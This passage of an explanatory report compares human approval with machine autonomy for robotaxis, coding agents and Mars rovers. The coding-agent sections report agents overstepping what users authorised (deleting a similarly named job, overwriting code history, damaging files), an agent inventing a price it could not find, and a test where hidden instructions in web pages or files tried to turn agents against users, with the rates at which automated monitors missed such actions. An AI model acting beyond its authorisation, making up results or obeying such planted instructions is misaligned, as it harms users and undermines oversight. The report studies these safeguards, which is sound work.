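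Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance and says he is working on legislation. In his report, he calls for clear safety benchmarks before the companies expand further. The evidence from San Francisco and Austin suggests that these benchmarks should cover how long cars wait during a surge and how often agents answer wrongly, since a limit on latency alone would have changed little in either case.

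### New rules and later stoppages

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted rules on 28 April 2026 that set licensing and training requirements for remote assistants (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. Local officials can close an area to driverless vehicles during an emergency, and a company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes of receiving the message. The emergency response provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert.

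The 30-second limit applies to calls from emergency services, not to questions from the cars. It would have ended the long waits on the hotline, but a company can answer a call promptly and still take a long time to move the car. In the ambulance's case, city staff first called the hotline at 5:28 PM, and at 5:55 they were still asking when a field team would arrive. The rule on closing an area goes further because it requires action, but even that may not be enough, since a car waiting for an answer or stuck in traffic can't necessarily leave when the company tells it to.

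The new reporting rules have a larger gap. The California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) defines a "vehicle immobilization", which companies must report, as a stop in an active traffic lane after which somebody has to retrieve the car or drive it, on the spot or remotely. A car that blocks a lane for 20 minutes, receives an answer and drives away doesn't meet this definition. Of the 1,593 stops during the blackout, at most 64 would have counted, and probably fewer, because some of the cars that staff retrieved were parked out of the way. The Assembly's paper nevertheless gives the blackout as an example of the problem. The CPUC's two-minute definition would cover these waits, but Waymo claims confidentiality for that data and disclosed the December total voluntarily.

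Waymo's cars have blocked streets in San Francisco again since then. On 4 July 2026 around a dozen got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display, some for so long that their batteries ran out. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* lists heavy traffic, crowds and unexpected road closures as the causes. In November cars stopped on flooded streets, and the company paused its service in the city, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco* (2026). Neither article mentions a backlog of questions, so we can't tell from these incidents whether the changes made after the blackout work. The incidents do suggest that even if cars respond correctly to dark signals, they will still stop in the road for many other reasons.

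The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of the Austin event. When it opened the investigation in January 2026, it expected to finish in 12 to 14 months, which would be early 2027.

The DMV's new rules also allow it to restrict part of a company's operations instead of suspending its whole permit. In November 2026 it barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways after three drove into a construction zone and another tried to get around police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. These cars went ahead when they should have stopped, so more human agents would have helped only if the cars had sent them a question first.

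## Coding agents and the permission prompt

A coding agent seldom fails the deadline test because it can usually wait all night for an answer without endangering anyone, whereas a waiting robotaxi can hold up an ambulance. Approval gates for coding agents fail because there are so many of them that people stop reading the prompts.

The agent works in a loop. A developer describes a task, such as fixing a program that crashes. The language model proposes one action, a surrounding program carries it out, and the model receives the result and proposes the next. For a small fix, the agent might search for the faulty function, read it, change a line, run the tests, read the error message and change the line again. A large task can take hundreds of steps.

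When a coding agent proposes a command, the surrounding program displays it in a permission prompt and waits for the developer to approve or refuse it. Developers can read code the agent writes before they use it, but a command takes effect as soon as it runs and may delete files, send data to another computer or change a live database.

A coding agent that starts work at 10 p.m. and reaches a permission prompt at 10:04 does nothing more until its developer returns in the morning. Staying at the desk to answer prompts isn't much better. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and one complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a faster tool.

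### How developers responded

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Many users also reduced the number of prompts they saw. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt. A narrow rule, such as one that permits a code formatter, is a sensible way to limit what the agent can do without approval. But many of the rules allowed any program written in a language such as Python. A program can do almost anything its user can, so Anthropic considers these rules nearly equivalent to allowing every command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks.

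The same thing happened at OpenAI, which makes the rival agent Codex. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found that a sizable minority of users inside the company allowed every command starting with "python".

The 97% figure is weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which doesn't get bored, approved 713 of 720 requests (99%) in one internal sample. Researchers have to ask or test users to find out whether they are reading the requests.

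Many developers admit that they don't read permission requests closely. Salerno and colleagues also surveyed practitioners, and of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Of the 16 agent users described in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three read the prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away.

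Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be much more careful when approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% did. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than those who hadn't (43%), and the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. These are self-reports, which probably make the developers look more careful than they are.

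*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents damaging files. The user's review, or lack of it, contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these cases the user had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for the user to judge the command (a few cases involved both). The reports cover only failures, so we can't tell from them how often a prompt prevented one.

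### The test with 1,053 people

In August 2026 Anthropic published the largest direct measurement so far of how often people stop a dangerous command. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers to work in an environment set up for the study. They knew it was a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

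The testers blocked the command 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
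| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have been a poor backup for auto mode. Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have raised the share of commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but just 5% of those it allowed.

They also did worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Auto mode's rate didn't change with session length.

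This looks like approval fatigue, but fatigue during the session explains only part of the failure, since the testers missed 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start. The 17% they caught was already below the 20% floor that Turan's simulation set for an exhausted reviewer. If the testers' results are typical, showing fewer prompts would raise the catch rate by at most about 12 percentage points, and reviewers would still miss most dangerous commands unless something else about the prompts changed.

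Fatigue may not fully explain the fall from 17% to 5% either. Testers who approve everything immediately get through more prompts than those who read them, so the testers who reached a fiftieth prompt may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor placed the dangerous prompt at random, or whether it tested for this possibility.

### How far to trust the result

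Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published the study in the post announcing that auto mode would become the default. The post doesn't list the dangerous commands or give false alarm rates for either reviewer in the experiment. Without those rates, a catch rate means little, because a reviewer who refuses every command catches 100% of the dangerous ones. Anthropic had published a low false alarm rate for auto mode in March, but it was for a different set of commands.

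The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, whereas a developer who approves the wrong command may lose a week's work. Testers might reasonably assume that the study's organisers have made the environment safe. But people often take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, so it isn't obvious in which direction the setting distorted the result.

An independent study suggests that low stakes can't be the whole explanation. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 unpaid volunteers approved or denied actions that an agent proposed. They had no files at risk either, but those who saw an ordinary approval prompt blocked 45% of the unsafe requests. However, judging requests was their whole task, they made only 12 decisions each, and half of the requests were unsafe. Anthropic's testers were busy with something else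 and met a single dangerous command among many harmless ones, which is closer to ordinary work, where dangerous commands are probably even rarer.

Automated review also doesn't always beat human approval. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, such as purchases and e-mails. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan's figures imply that people asked to approve each action blocked about 60% of the seven, and a model reviewing each action blocked about 54%. The difference is too small to show which was better. But Yan's participants, like Hossain's, did several times as well as Anthropic's testers.

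The 13.6% figure is reasonable evidence of how badly people review an agent's actions when a rare dangerous command interrupts other work, but it is not a general measure of how well they can review them. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is wide enough that auto mode would probably still do better under those conditions in a repeat of the study with better controls.

Yan's main comparison involved a third arrangement, in which people set a rule in advance for each kind of action: allow it, ask about it or never do it. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the tiring decisions that standing rules should, in theory, spare them. This group blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than people who had no rules and were asked to approve every action. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.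 An "ask" rule is only another approval gate, so people who want the protection of a standing limit have to be willing to choose "never".

### Harm in real sessions

From May to June 2026, Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A 7 meant harm on the scale of deleting rows from a live service's production database.

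Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of severity 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode also had the lower rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These developers were working on their own projects, which removes the main objection to the tester study. But they chose which kind of review to use rather than being randomly assigned one. If people tend to switch to manual approval when they work on a production database, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if both kinds of review are equally good.

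The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, six of which contain serious harm. If the safety systems flag 100 sessions in manual mode and 250 in auto mode, including all the harmful ones, the rates are 6% and 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally dangerous. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so readers can't rule out that a difference in flagging explains the gap.

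Using a model as the grader creates a further problem. Anthropic had found earlier that auto mode's most common mistake is treating an action as approved when the user hadn't approved it. The grader had to make almost the same judgment, so if it tends to make the same mistake, it will count some of the harm that auto mode let through as something the user had requested. Having people grade a random sample of the sessions, without knowing which mode was used, would show how much this affects the results.

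### How auto mode decides

Auto mode replaces most prompts with a series of checks. Anthropic describes the design in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026:

1. Reading and searching files is allowed at once. So is editing files within the project, because the developer can review and undo those changes later.
2. Other actions, including most shell commands and web requests, go to a quick check. A language model answers only whether to block the action, with instructions to block when in doubt.
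3. If the quick check flags an action, the model examines it again and reasons through the case before deciding.
4. If the second check blocks the action too, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the system stops and asks the person. If the agent is running where nobody can answer, the session ends.

The developer's narrow rules still apply in auto mode, but rules broad enough to permit almost any command are set aside. Since March, Anthropic has added a category of actions that auto mode is designed never to approve, such as sending code or passwords outside the organisation. To take such an action, a developer has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

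The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but wrong justification can't influence its decision. It mainly checks whether the user has authorised this particular action. An action can serve the user's goal and still exceed what the user allowed. In one case that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to someone else.

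Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic about its customers, reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. At the robotics company Nuro, an agent that an engineer started at 10 p.m. worked until 5 a.m. and left three proposed code changes for him to review.

Auto mode became the default for individual subscribers and small teams in August 2026. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Sessions started by other programs, and those using a configuration for US health data, still begin with manual approval.

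### What auto mode blocks and misses

In March Anthropic tested the two checks on three sets of actions: 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases of overreach, in which an agent had tried something dangerous that the user hadn't authorised, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
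|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the quick check had stopped. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff because an agent that gets stuck on one action in twelve would be nearly as annoying as the prompts. With a false alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent that takes 1,000 actions triggers about four false alarms, and after each one it usually has to make one more attempt using a different approach.

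The 17% is about nine missed actions out of 52. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, because Anthropic took the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. It can't be used to judge whether auto mode is better than a person, since people had caught some of these actions themselves.

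In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, one user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the model took this as permission to overwrite the change's history. The user can judge consent better than the model, because only the user knows what the request was meant to cover. Anthropic tried rewording the model's instructions but found no version that fixed the problem without drawbacks that outweighed the benefit.

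The company has since made stronger claims for auto mode. In March it wrote that switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. In August it said auto mode had matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. The two statements are compatible because the August comparison was with the average user, who doesn't review actions very carefully.

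Anthropic had also improved the program by then. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it with synthetic attacks and recommended changes. The share of attacks the program missed then fell from 12% to 7%. Some of the improvement was on attacks Anthropic had never had access to, so tuning the program to the test can't explain all of it.

In August, Anthropic still advised people to review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who turns off auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on live systems. A manager at Garner Health, which gives Claude Code to all 550 of its employees, has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic sells Claude and chose these examples, but the division of labour makes sense because it saves people's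 attention for the actions that matter most.

### OpenAI's automated reviewer

OpenAI introduced a similar system for Codex, called Auto-review, in April 2026. Codex normally works inside a sandbox and has to ask before doing anything outside it. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, a second agent takes over answering those requests, while the sandbox's limits on files and network access stay the same.

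Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After those refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times. Hossain's volunteers typically took 16 seconds to judge an ordinary prompt, and at that pace reviewing all of them would have taken more than three hours.

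Auto-review caught 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach. Auto mode caught 83% of Anthropic's 52 cases, but those were real and probably harder, so the difference doesn't show that Auto-review is better. Trębacz and colleagues also say that Auto-review does not guarantee security and never examines what the agent does inside the sandbox.

Anthropic paid for the only direct comparison. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, ran 72 scenarios ten times each. In every scenario, a web page or file contained hidden instructions designed to turn an agent against its user. No attempt succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

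This difference comes mainly from the models rather than the two reviewers. With no reviewer, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's models only 0.09% of the time, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. Against OpenAI's model, they succeeded 19.03% of the time without a reviewer, and Auto-review prevented more than two thirds of the successful attacks. OpenAI had also released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the result.

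### Rejecting plans and approving commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual commands. Users who approve commands with little scrutiny apparently read the plans and object to some of them.

The comparison shows that people make real decisions about plans, but the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous ones. People may reject a plan because they have changed their minds, prefer another method or want to add a detail, none of which has much to do with safety. Plans may also deserve rejection more often than commands do, since most commands are routine.

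It does fit what developers say they care about. When Wu and colleagues asked them why they intervene while an agent is working, the most common reasons were that it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they asked for (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A developer can judge the direction of the work from a plan in plain language, but can hardly judge it from one command out of two hundred.

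Reviewing a plan also takes much less time. At 16 seconds each, reviewing 100 commands takes about 27 minutes. A reviewer who spent five minutes on the plan and 30 seconds on each of ten important commands would finish in ten minutes.

Errors tend to begin early enough for plan approval to be useful, at least in other kinds of agent work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traces the origin of the error in 95 failed runs, mostly research questions that several agents worked on together. Half of the errors began within the first 18% of the run. In 37 runs, the error arose while the agents were settling the scope of the task or deciding what to do. In another 34, it arose while they were carrying out a step, when a person who had approved a sound plan would no longer be looking. A language model did this analysis, so the numbers are approximate.

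Approving a plan therefore can't replace checks on commands, because an agent that overreaches is doing something the user didn't agree to. An approved plan might make those checks more accurate, though nobody has yet published a test of this. Auto mode's typical mistake is to read too much into a vague request, and a plan that lists exactly which files, branches or databases the agent may change leaves less to interpret.

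Developers would also like to choose when the agent stops. In Wu's survey, 65% wanted it to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% when its instructions were ambiguous. Salerno and colleagues recommend that a permission prompt let people refuse either one command or the whole approach. Otherwise an agent that receives a "no" may look for another way to do what the user didn't want done at all.

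### What a reviewer needs to see

An ordinary permission prompt, like Citigroup's warning screen, can leave out the one fact that matters. Hossain and colleagues give the example of an agent that prepares accounts for an outside auditor, who is supposed to receive only summary totals. The agent copies the individual invoices into a file and, several steps later, asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is on the approved list and the file has an ordinary name, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

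Hossain's 80 volunteers each used one of four versions of the prompt, with 20 people per version. The first and simplest gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but summed up their combined effect in a sentence or two, for example by stating that the attachment contained raw invoice rows.

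| What the prompt showed | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Typical decision time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 |
| Instructions and full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 |
| Instructions, log and summary of the effect | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The summary may have helped further, but the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. The summary showed no benefit when the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps. In those cases, reviewers with the summary approved seven of 30 unsafe requests, the same number as reviewers with only the log.

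More information can also make people too confident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies, each with 12 participants, of an agent that looks things up on the web. In the first, participants used the agent's normal display, which listed every step. One task was to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for a family visiting an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had made up an estimate of the youth price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three of those six participants noticed.

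The researchers then compared different ways of summarising the agent's work. When the answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had looked reasonable. The same could happen with plans, since a plan also describes a process, and a reviewer could be reassured by a sensible-looking one without checking whether it will do what they want.

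The last study tested a new display built around requirements and assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people who had used the old display. A company that measured only its reviewers' speed would have counted the new display as a success. The study had 12 participants, so these results are suggestive at best.

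Better prompts also take longer to read. Hossain's most effective version took twice as long as the simplest one, and reviewers rated it much more demanding. Reviewing the 720 requests in OpenAI's sample at 33 seconds each would take more than six and a half hours, so a prompt that people can judge is practical only if something else has already handled most of the requests.

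## Mars rovers: choosing routes and targets without waiting for Earth

A rover on Mars, like a coding agent left overnight, can usually stop and wait for an answer without coming to harm. But a rover's working life is limited, and waiting uses up days it could spend driving or examining rocks. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the agency's rovers, has therefore given them software that chooses much of their path, and some of the rocks they examine, without human approval.

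### Why one question can cost a day

A radio signal takes roughly 4 to 24 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, depending on the planets' positions (Buntz, 2026, *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*). A rover would therefore wait roughly 8 to 48 minutes for an answer to a question, even if people replied immediately. This delay rules out steering by joystick, but a rover could still ask several questions a day if people were always in contact and ready to answer.

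Most of a rover's images reach Earth through spacecraft orbiting Mars, which pass over the rover only a few times a day. The team on Earth then studies the terrain and the rover's condition, draws a route, tests the commands and sends them for the next sol, or Martian day, which lasts about 24 hours and 40 minutes. If the rover meets something unexpected in the morning and stops, it may not move again until the following sol. The wait can be longer on weekends and holidays, when the team typically makes no new plans, according to NASA's rover blog.

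On 19 June 2025 NASA's newest rover, Perseverance, drove 411.7 metres in about 4 hours and 24 minutes, its longest distance in one sol (*JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025)*). At that pace it covers 50 metres in 32 minutes. Suppose that it had needed approval for every 50 metres, with the first stretch approved in advance and a signal time of 20 minutes each way:

| Arrangement | Distance in one sol (metres) | Sols needed for 400 metres |
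|---|---|---|
| The rover picks its own path | 412 | 1 |
| People approve each stretch instantly over a constant link | 200 | 2 |
| People approve one stretch per sol | 50 | 8 |

Waiting for the signal to travel halves the distance the rover covers, and waiting for the daily planning cycle cuts it to about an eighth. The 50-metre stretch is an assumption, and people could approve longer ones on open ground. But at that length, a rover that needed approval for each stretch would cover only 50 metres over a three-sol weekend. In February 2022, Perseverance drove 509.75 metres under a single three-sol plan.

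Real missions show a similar difference, though other factors make the comparison less clear. In spring 2022 the Perseverance team wanted to reach an ancient river delta quickly. Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues (2023) report in *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* that the rover drove 5,063 metres in 31 sols and that its own software planned 94.8% of the driving. Among earlier rovers, Opportunity drove the fastest 5 kilometres, in 96 sols, and Curiosity needed 240. But the Perseverance team had also cut back science and shortened its planning day to make more time for driving, while wheel damage and different priorities had limited Curiosity's use of self-driving. Rankin and colleagues still rank multi-sol self-driving first among the changes that gained driving time.

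Perseverance crossed a boulder field called Snowdrift Peak in six sols of self-driving, not counting stops for science. Del Sesto, one of the engineers, estimated that Curiosity would probably have taken 12 sols longer (Universe Today's *NASA's Perseverance Rover is Setting Records on Mars*). This is an insider's estimate, but it compares only driving time over the same rocks.

### How Perseverance finds its way

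People choose a series of waypoints, and the rover's AutoNav software finds a path between them:

1. **Image.** Two cameras photograph the ground ahead, about once for every metre driven. The differences between the two pictures show how far away each point is.
2. **Map hazards.** The software turns these distances into a three-dimensional map of rocks and slopes.
3. **Choose a path.** It considers about 1,700 possible paths, typically within 6 metres of the rover, and ranks them by factors such as travel time and roughness. It then runs a slower collision check on only the few best, which saves computing time, according to *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026).
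4. **Move.** The rover drives along the chosen path while the software works on the next images.

Earlier rovers had to stop for about two minutes at each step to do this work. Self-driving could make them 4 to 10 times slower overall than following a route drawn by people, so their teams used it for less than 7% of their driving. Perseverance has a second computer for image processing, so it seldom has to pause and drives itself nearly as fast as it follows a route planned on Earth.

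Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2023) report in *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (*Science Robotics*) that AutoNav evaluated 88% of the 17.7 kilometres Perseverance travelled in its first Martian year, or about 15.6 kilometres. The previous best was 2.4 kilometres, which Opportunity took 14 years to reach. By 11 October 2026 Perseverance had driven 45.22 kilometres, farther than any other vehicle on another world (Verma 2026, *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World*), and more than 90% of that was autonomous (Engadget, *NASA's Perseverance rover breaks record for off-world driving distance*).

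These percentages measure how far the rover drove by itself, not how many of the decisions it made. When a person places a waypoint 100 metres away, that is one choice, and the software makes many small ones on the way there. The rover could drive 90% of the distance by itself while people chose every destination.

Uncertainty about its position also limits how far the rover can go alone. The position estimate drifts as the rover moves, so the software has to treat each hazard on the map as larger than it is. Universe Today's *NASA's Techno-Wizardry Grants The Perseverance Rover Greater Autonomy* describes an attempted drive through a narrow corridor on sol 385, when the uncertainty grew until the rover was in effect lost and couldn't continue without human help. The longest drive without people choosing the path, 699.9 metres over three sols, came a few weeks later.

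The team has since added software that locates the rover by comparing its pictures with images from orbit, so the rover no longer depends on Earth for its position. The software runs on a processor originally used for the Ingenuity helicopter, which travelled to Mars with the rover.

### Choosing rocks with AEGIS

Curiosity, which landed in 2012, carries ChemCam, which fires a laser at a rock and analyses the light from the vapour to find out what the rock contains. The instrument has a narrow field of view and needs precise aim. When the rover arrives somewhere new, scientists can't choose a target until they have seen pictures, and by the time their choice reaches Mars, the rover may be due to drive on.

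AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science) lets the rover choose which rocks to measure. The software finds rocks in an image from the navigation camera, discards unsuitable ones and ranks the rest. It then points ChemCam at the best target and takes the measurement at once, as its engineers Francis and Estlin explain in *Automating Science on Mars* (2018).

In a second mode, people choose the target and AEGIS corrects the aim. Government Executive (2017) notes that a command off by a pixel or two can miss a narrow mineral vein, and that the team may not get another chance.

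Francis, Estlin and colleagues (2017), in *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory*, evaluated the system after its first year of routine use. Over the last 2.5 kilometres of driving into unexplored terrain, AEGIS picked the most desired kind of material more than 93% of the time, compared with about 24% expected without intelligent targeting. They also report that every observation produced usable geochemical data and that the system greatly reduced lost time.

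The comparison is with blind pointing, the right baseline when nobody on Earth can reply before the rover leaves. It doesn't show that AEGIS chooses as well as a scientist who has seen the pictures. Soon after AEGIS was introduced, people still selected most of ChemCam's targets, according to *Mars Rover Curiosity Can Now Fire Laser On Its Own*. They used AEGIS when they couldn't, such as in the middle of a long drive. The team had used it 54 times by June 2017 (*Laser Targeting AI Yields More Mars Science* (2017)).

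A bad choice by AEGIS wastes a little power and a few laser pulses. Asking Earth first could take a sol, so the wait would rarely be worthwhile even if the human reviewer were always right.

The 93% figure also depends on people having chosen the target material beforehand. A program that ranks rocks by a known preference could pass over a strange one that nobody had thought to describe. AEGIS explores new places, but the score doesn't measure how well it would recognise a new kind of rock.

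### What people still decide

The team decides where Perseverance should go and what it should do there, but since October 2023 the rover has had more freedom over timing. Before then, it carried out each activity at a time fixed in advance on Earth. Now its onboard planner adjusts the schedule to current conditions and to how long activities really take, which has cut idle time significantly, according to JPL engineers Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026) in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*.

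People also mark "keep-out" zones. AutoNav recognises shapes, such as large rocks and steep slopes, but it can mistake smooth sand for safe ground. In 2009 the rover Spirit drove into a sand trap and never got out. Planners mark possible sand traps, along with places the software would not otherwise avoid, such as a rock that scientists want to study or a sample tube lying on the ground. They can set these standing limits during the ordinary planning cycle, so the rover doesn't have to stop for approval.

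The team changes some of the limits as it learns more. Verma writes that after running thousands of simulations, engineers raised the rover's maximum allowed tilt to 24 degrees and reduced the clearance it needs under its body to 20 centimetres. This is a good use of human approval, because the team can take as long as it likes to decide on a new limit, and the rover can apply it thousands of times.

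Irreversible steps deserve a person's attention even when waiting for it takes a sol. Perseverance seals rock cores in tubes, and ScienceAlert's *NASA Rover Breaks Record For Longest Road Trip on Another Planet* reports that it had seven empty ones left in May 2025. A poor route only wastes some driving time, but the rover can't reuse a tube filled with a poor sample. Some of the clay-bearing rocks it found that spring also broke easily when handled. The team decided to return to an earlier site with the strongest signs of clay, and AutoNav could handle the path. The record drive of June 2025 was part of that return.

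### The drives a language model planned

In December 2025 JPL also tried having an AI choose the waypoints. Its engineers used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to plan two drives for Perseverance. The rover covered 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

Claude received orbital images, slope data and material from JPL's years of driving the rover. It identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, built a path from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised the route, and wrote the commands. The engineers ran the commands through a simulation of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, and reviewed the route before sending it.

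The review changed little, but one correction mattered. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* explains that the route ran through a narrow gap between sand ripples. The ripples were clearer in ground-level pictures, which Claude didn't have, so the drivers divided that part of the route more precisely. AutoNav would probably have steered the rover around a boulder, but it can't detect sand by itself, so this was the kind of error most likely to get past every later check. Anthropic doesn't say whether the original route would have taken the rover onto the ripples.

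JPL's announcement says the model created the route "without the input of human route planners", but NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* shows that human drivers set the first part of the second drive, using images from the rover. Anthropic says that Claude lacked the ground-level pictures, although JPL says the model used the same imagery that human planners rely on. NASA's map also shows "keep-in" zones, the only areas where AutoNav was allowed to choose a path.

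Two successful drives are weak evidence of how often such routes would fail. A planner whose routes failed one time in four would still succeed twice in a row 56% of the time. People had also reviewed these routes before the drives. Neither organisation describes a comparison in which people and the model planned the same drive separately.

The engineers estimate that using Claude will halve the time it takes to plan a route. Anthropic, which sells Claude, published that estimate. Even if it is right, the rover still has to wait for its next contact with Earth. Claude would save the team work, which might let them plan more drives. Human approval also adds unusually little delay, because the route is already on Earth and a person can check it while the rover waits for its next instructions. As of October 2026, the team was still exploring how generative AI could propose routes for AutoNav.

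### Ingenuity's last flight

Ingenuity, the small helicopter that came with Perseverance, had to fly without any help from Earth. NASA planned five flights over 30 days, but Ingenuity made 72 over almost three years (EarthSky's *NASA reports on Ingenuity Mars helicopter accident*). The last, on 18 January 2024, damaged its rotor blades too badly for it to fly again.

The helicopter navigated with a downward-facing camera. Software tracked rocks and other features from one picture to the next and calculated the helicopter's position and speed from their apparent movement. Engineers had designed this system for flat, pebbly ground, but by Flight 72 Ingenuity was among steep, largely featureless sand ripples. JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* reports that, most likely, the navigation system had too few features to track. The resulting errors left the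 helicopter moving sideways at high speed (NTD's *NASA Identifies Why Mars Helicopter 'Ingenuity' Crashed on Its Final Flight*).

The investigators had no eyewitnesses and no flight recorder, and they say the data fit several explanations. Håvard Grip, the helicopter's first pilot, told a scientific meeting that steep slopes may have contributed, according to SpaceNews.

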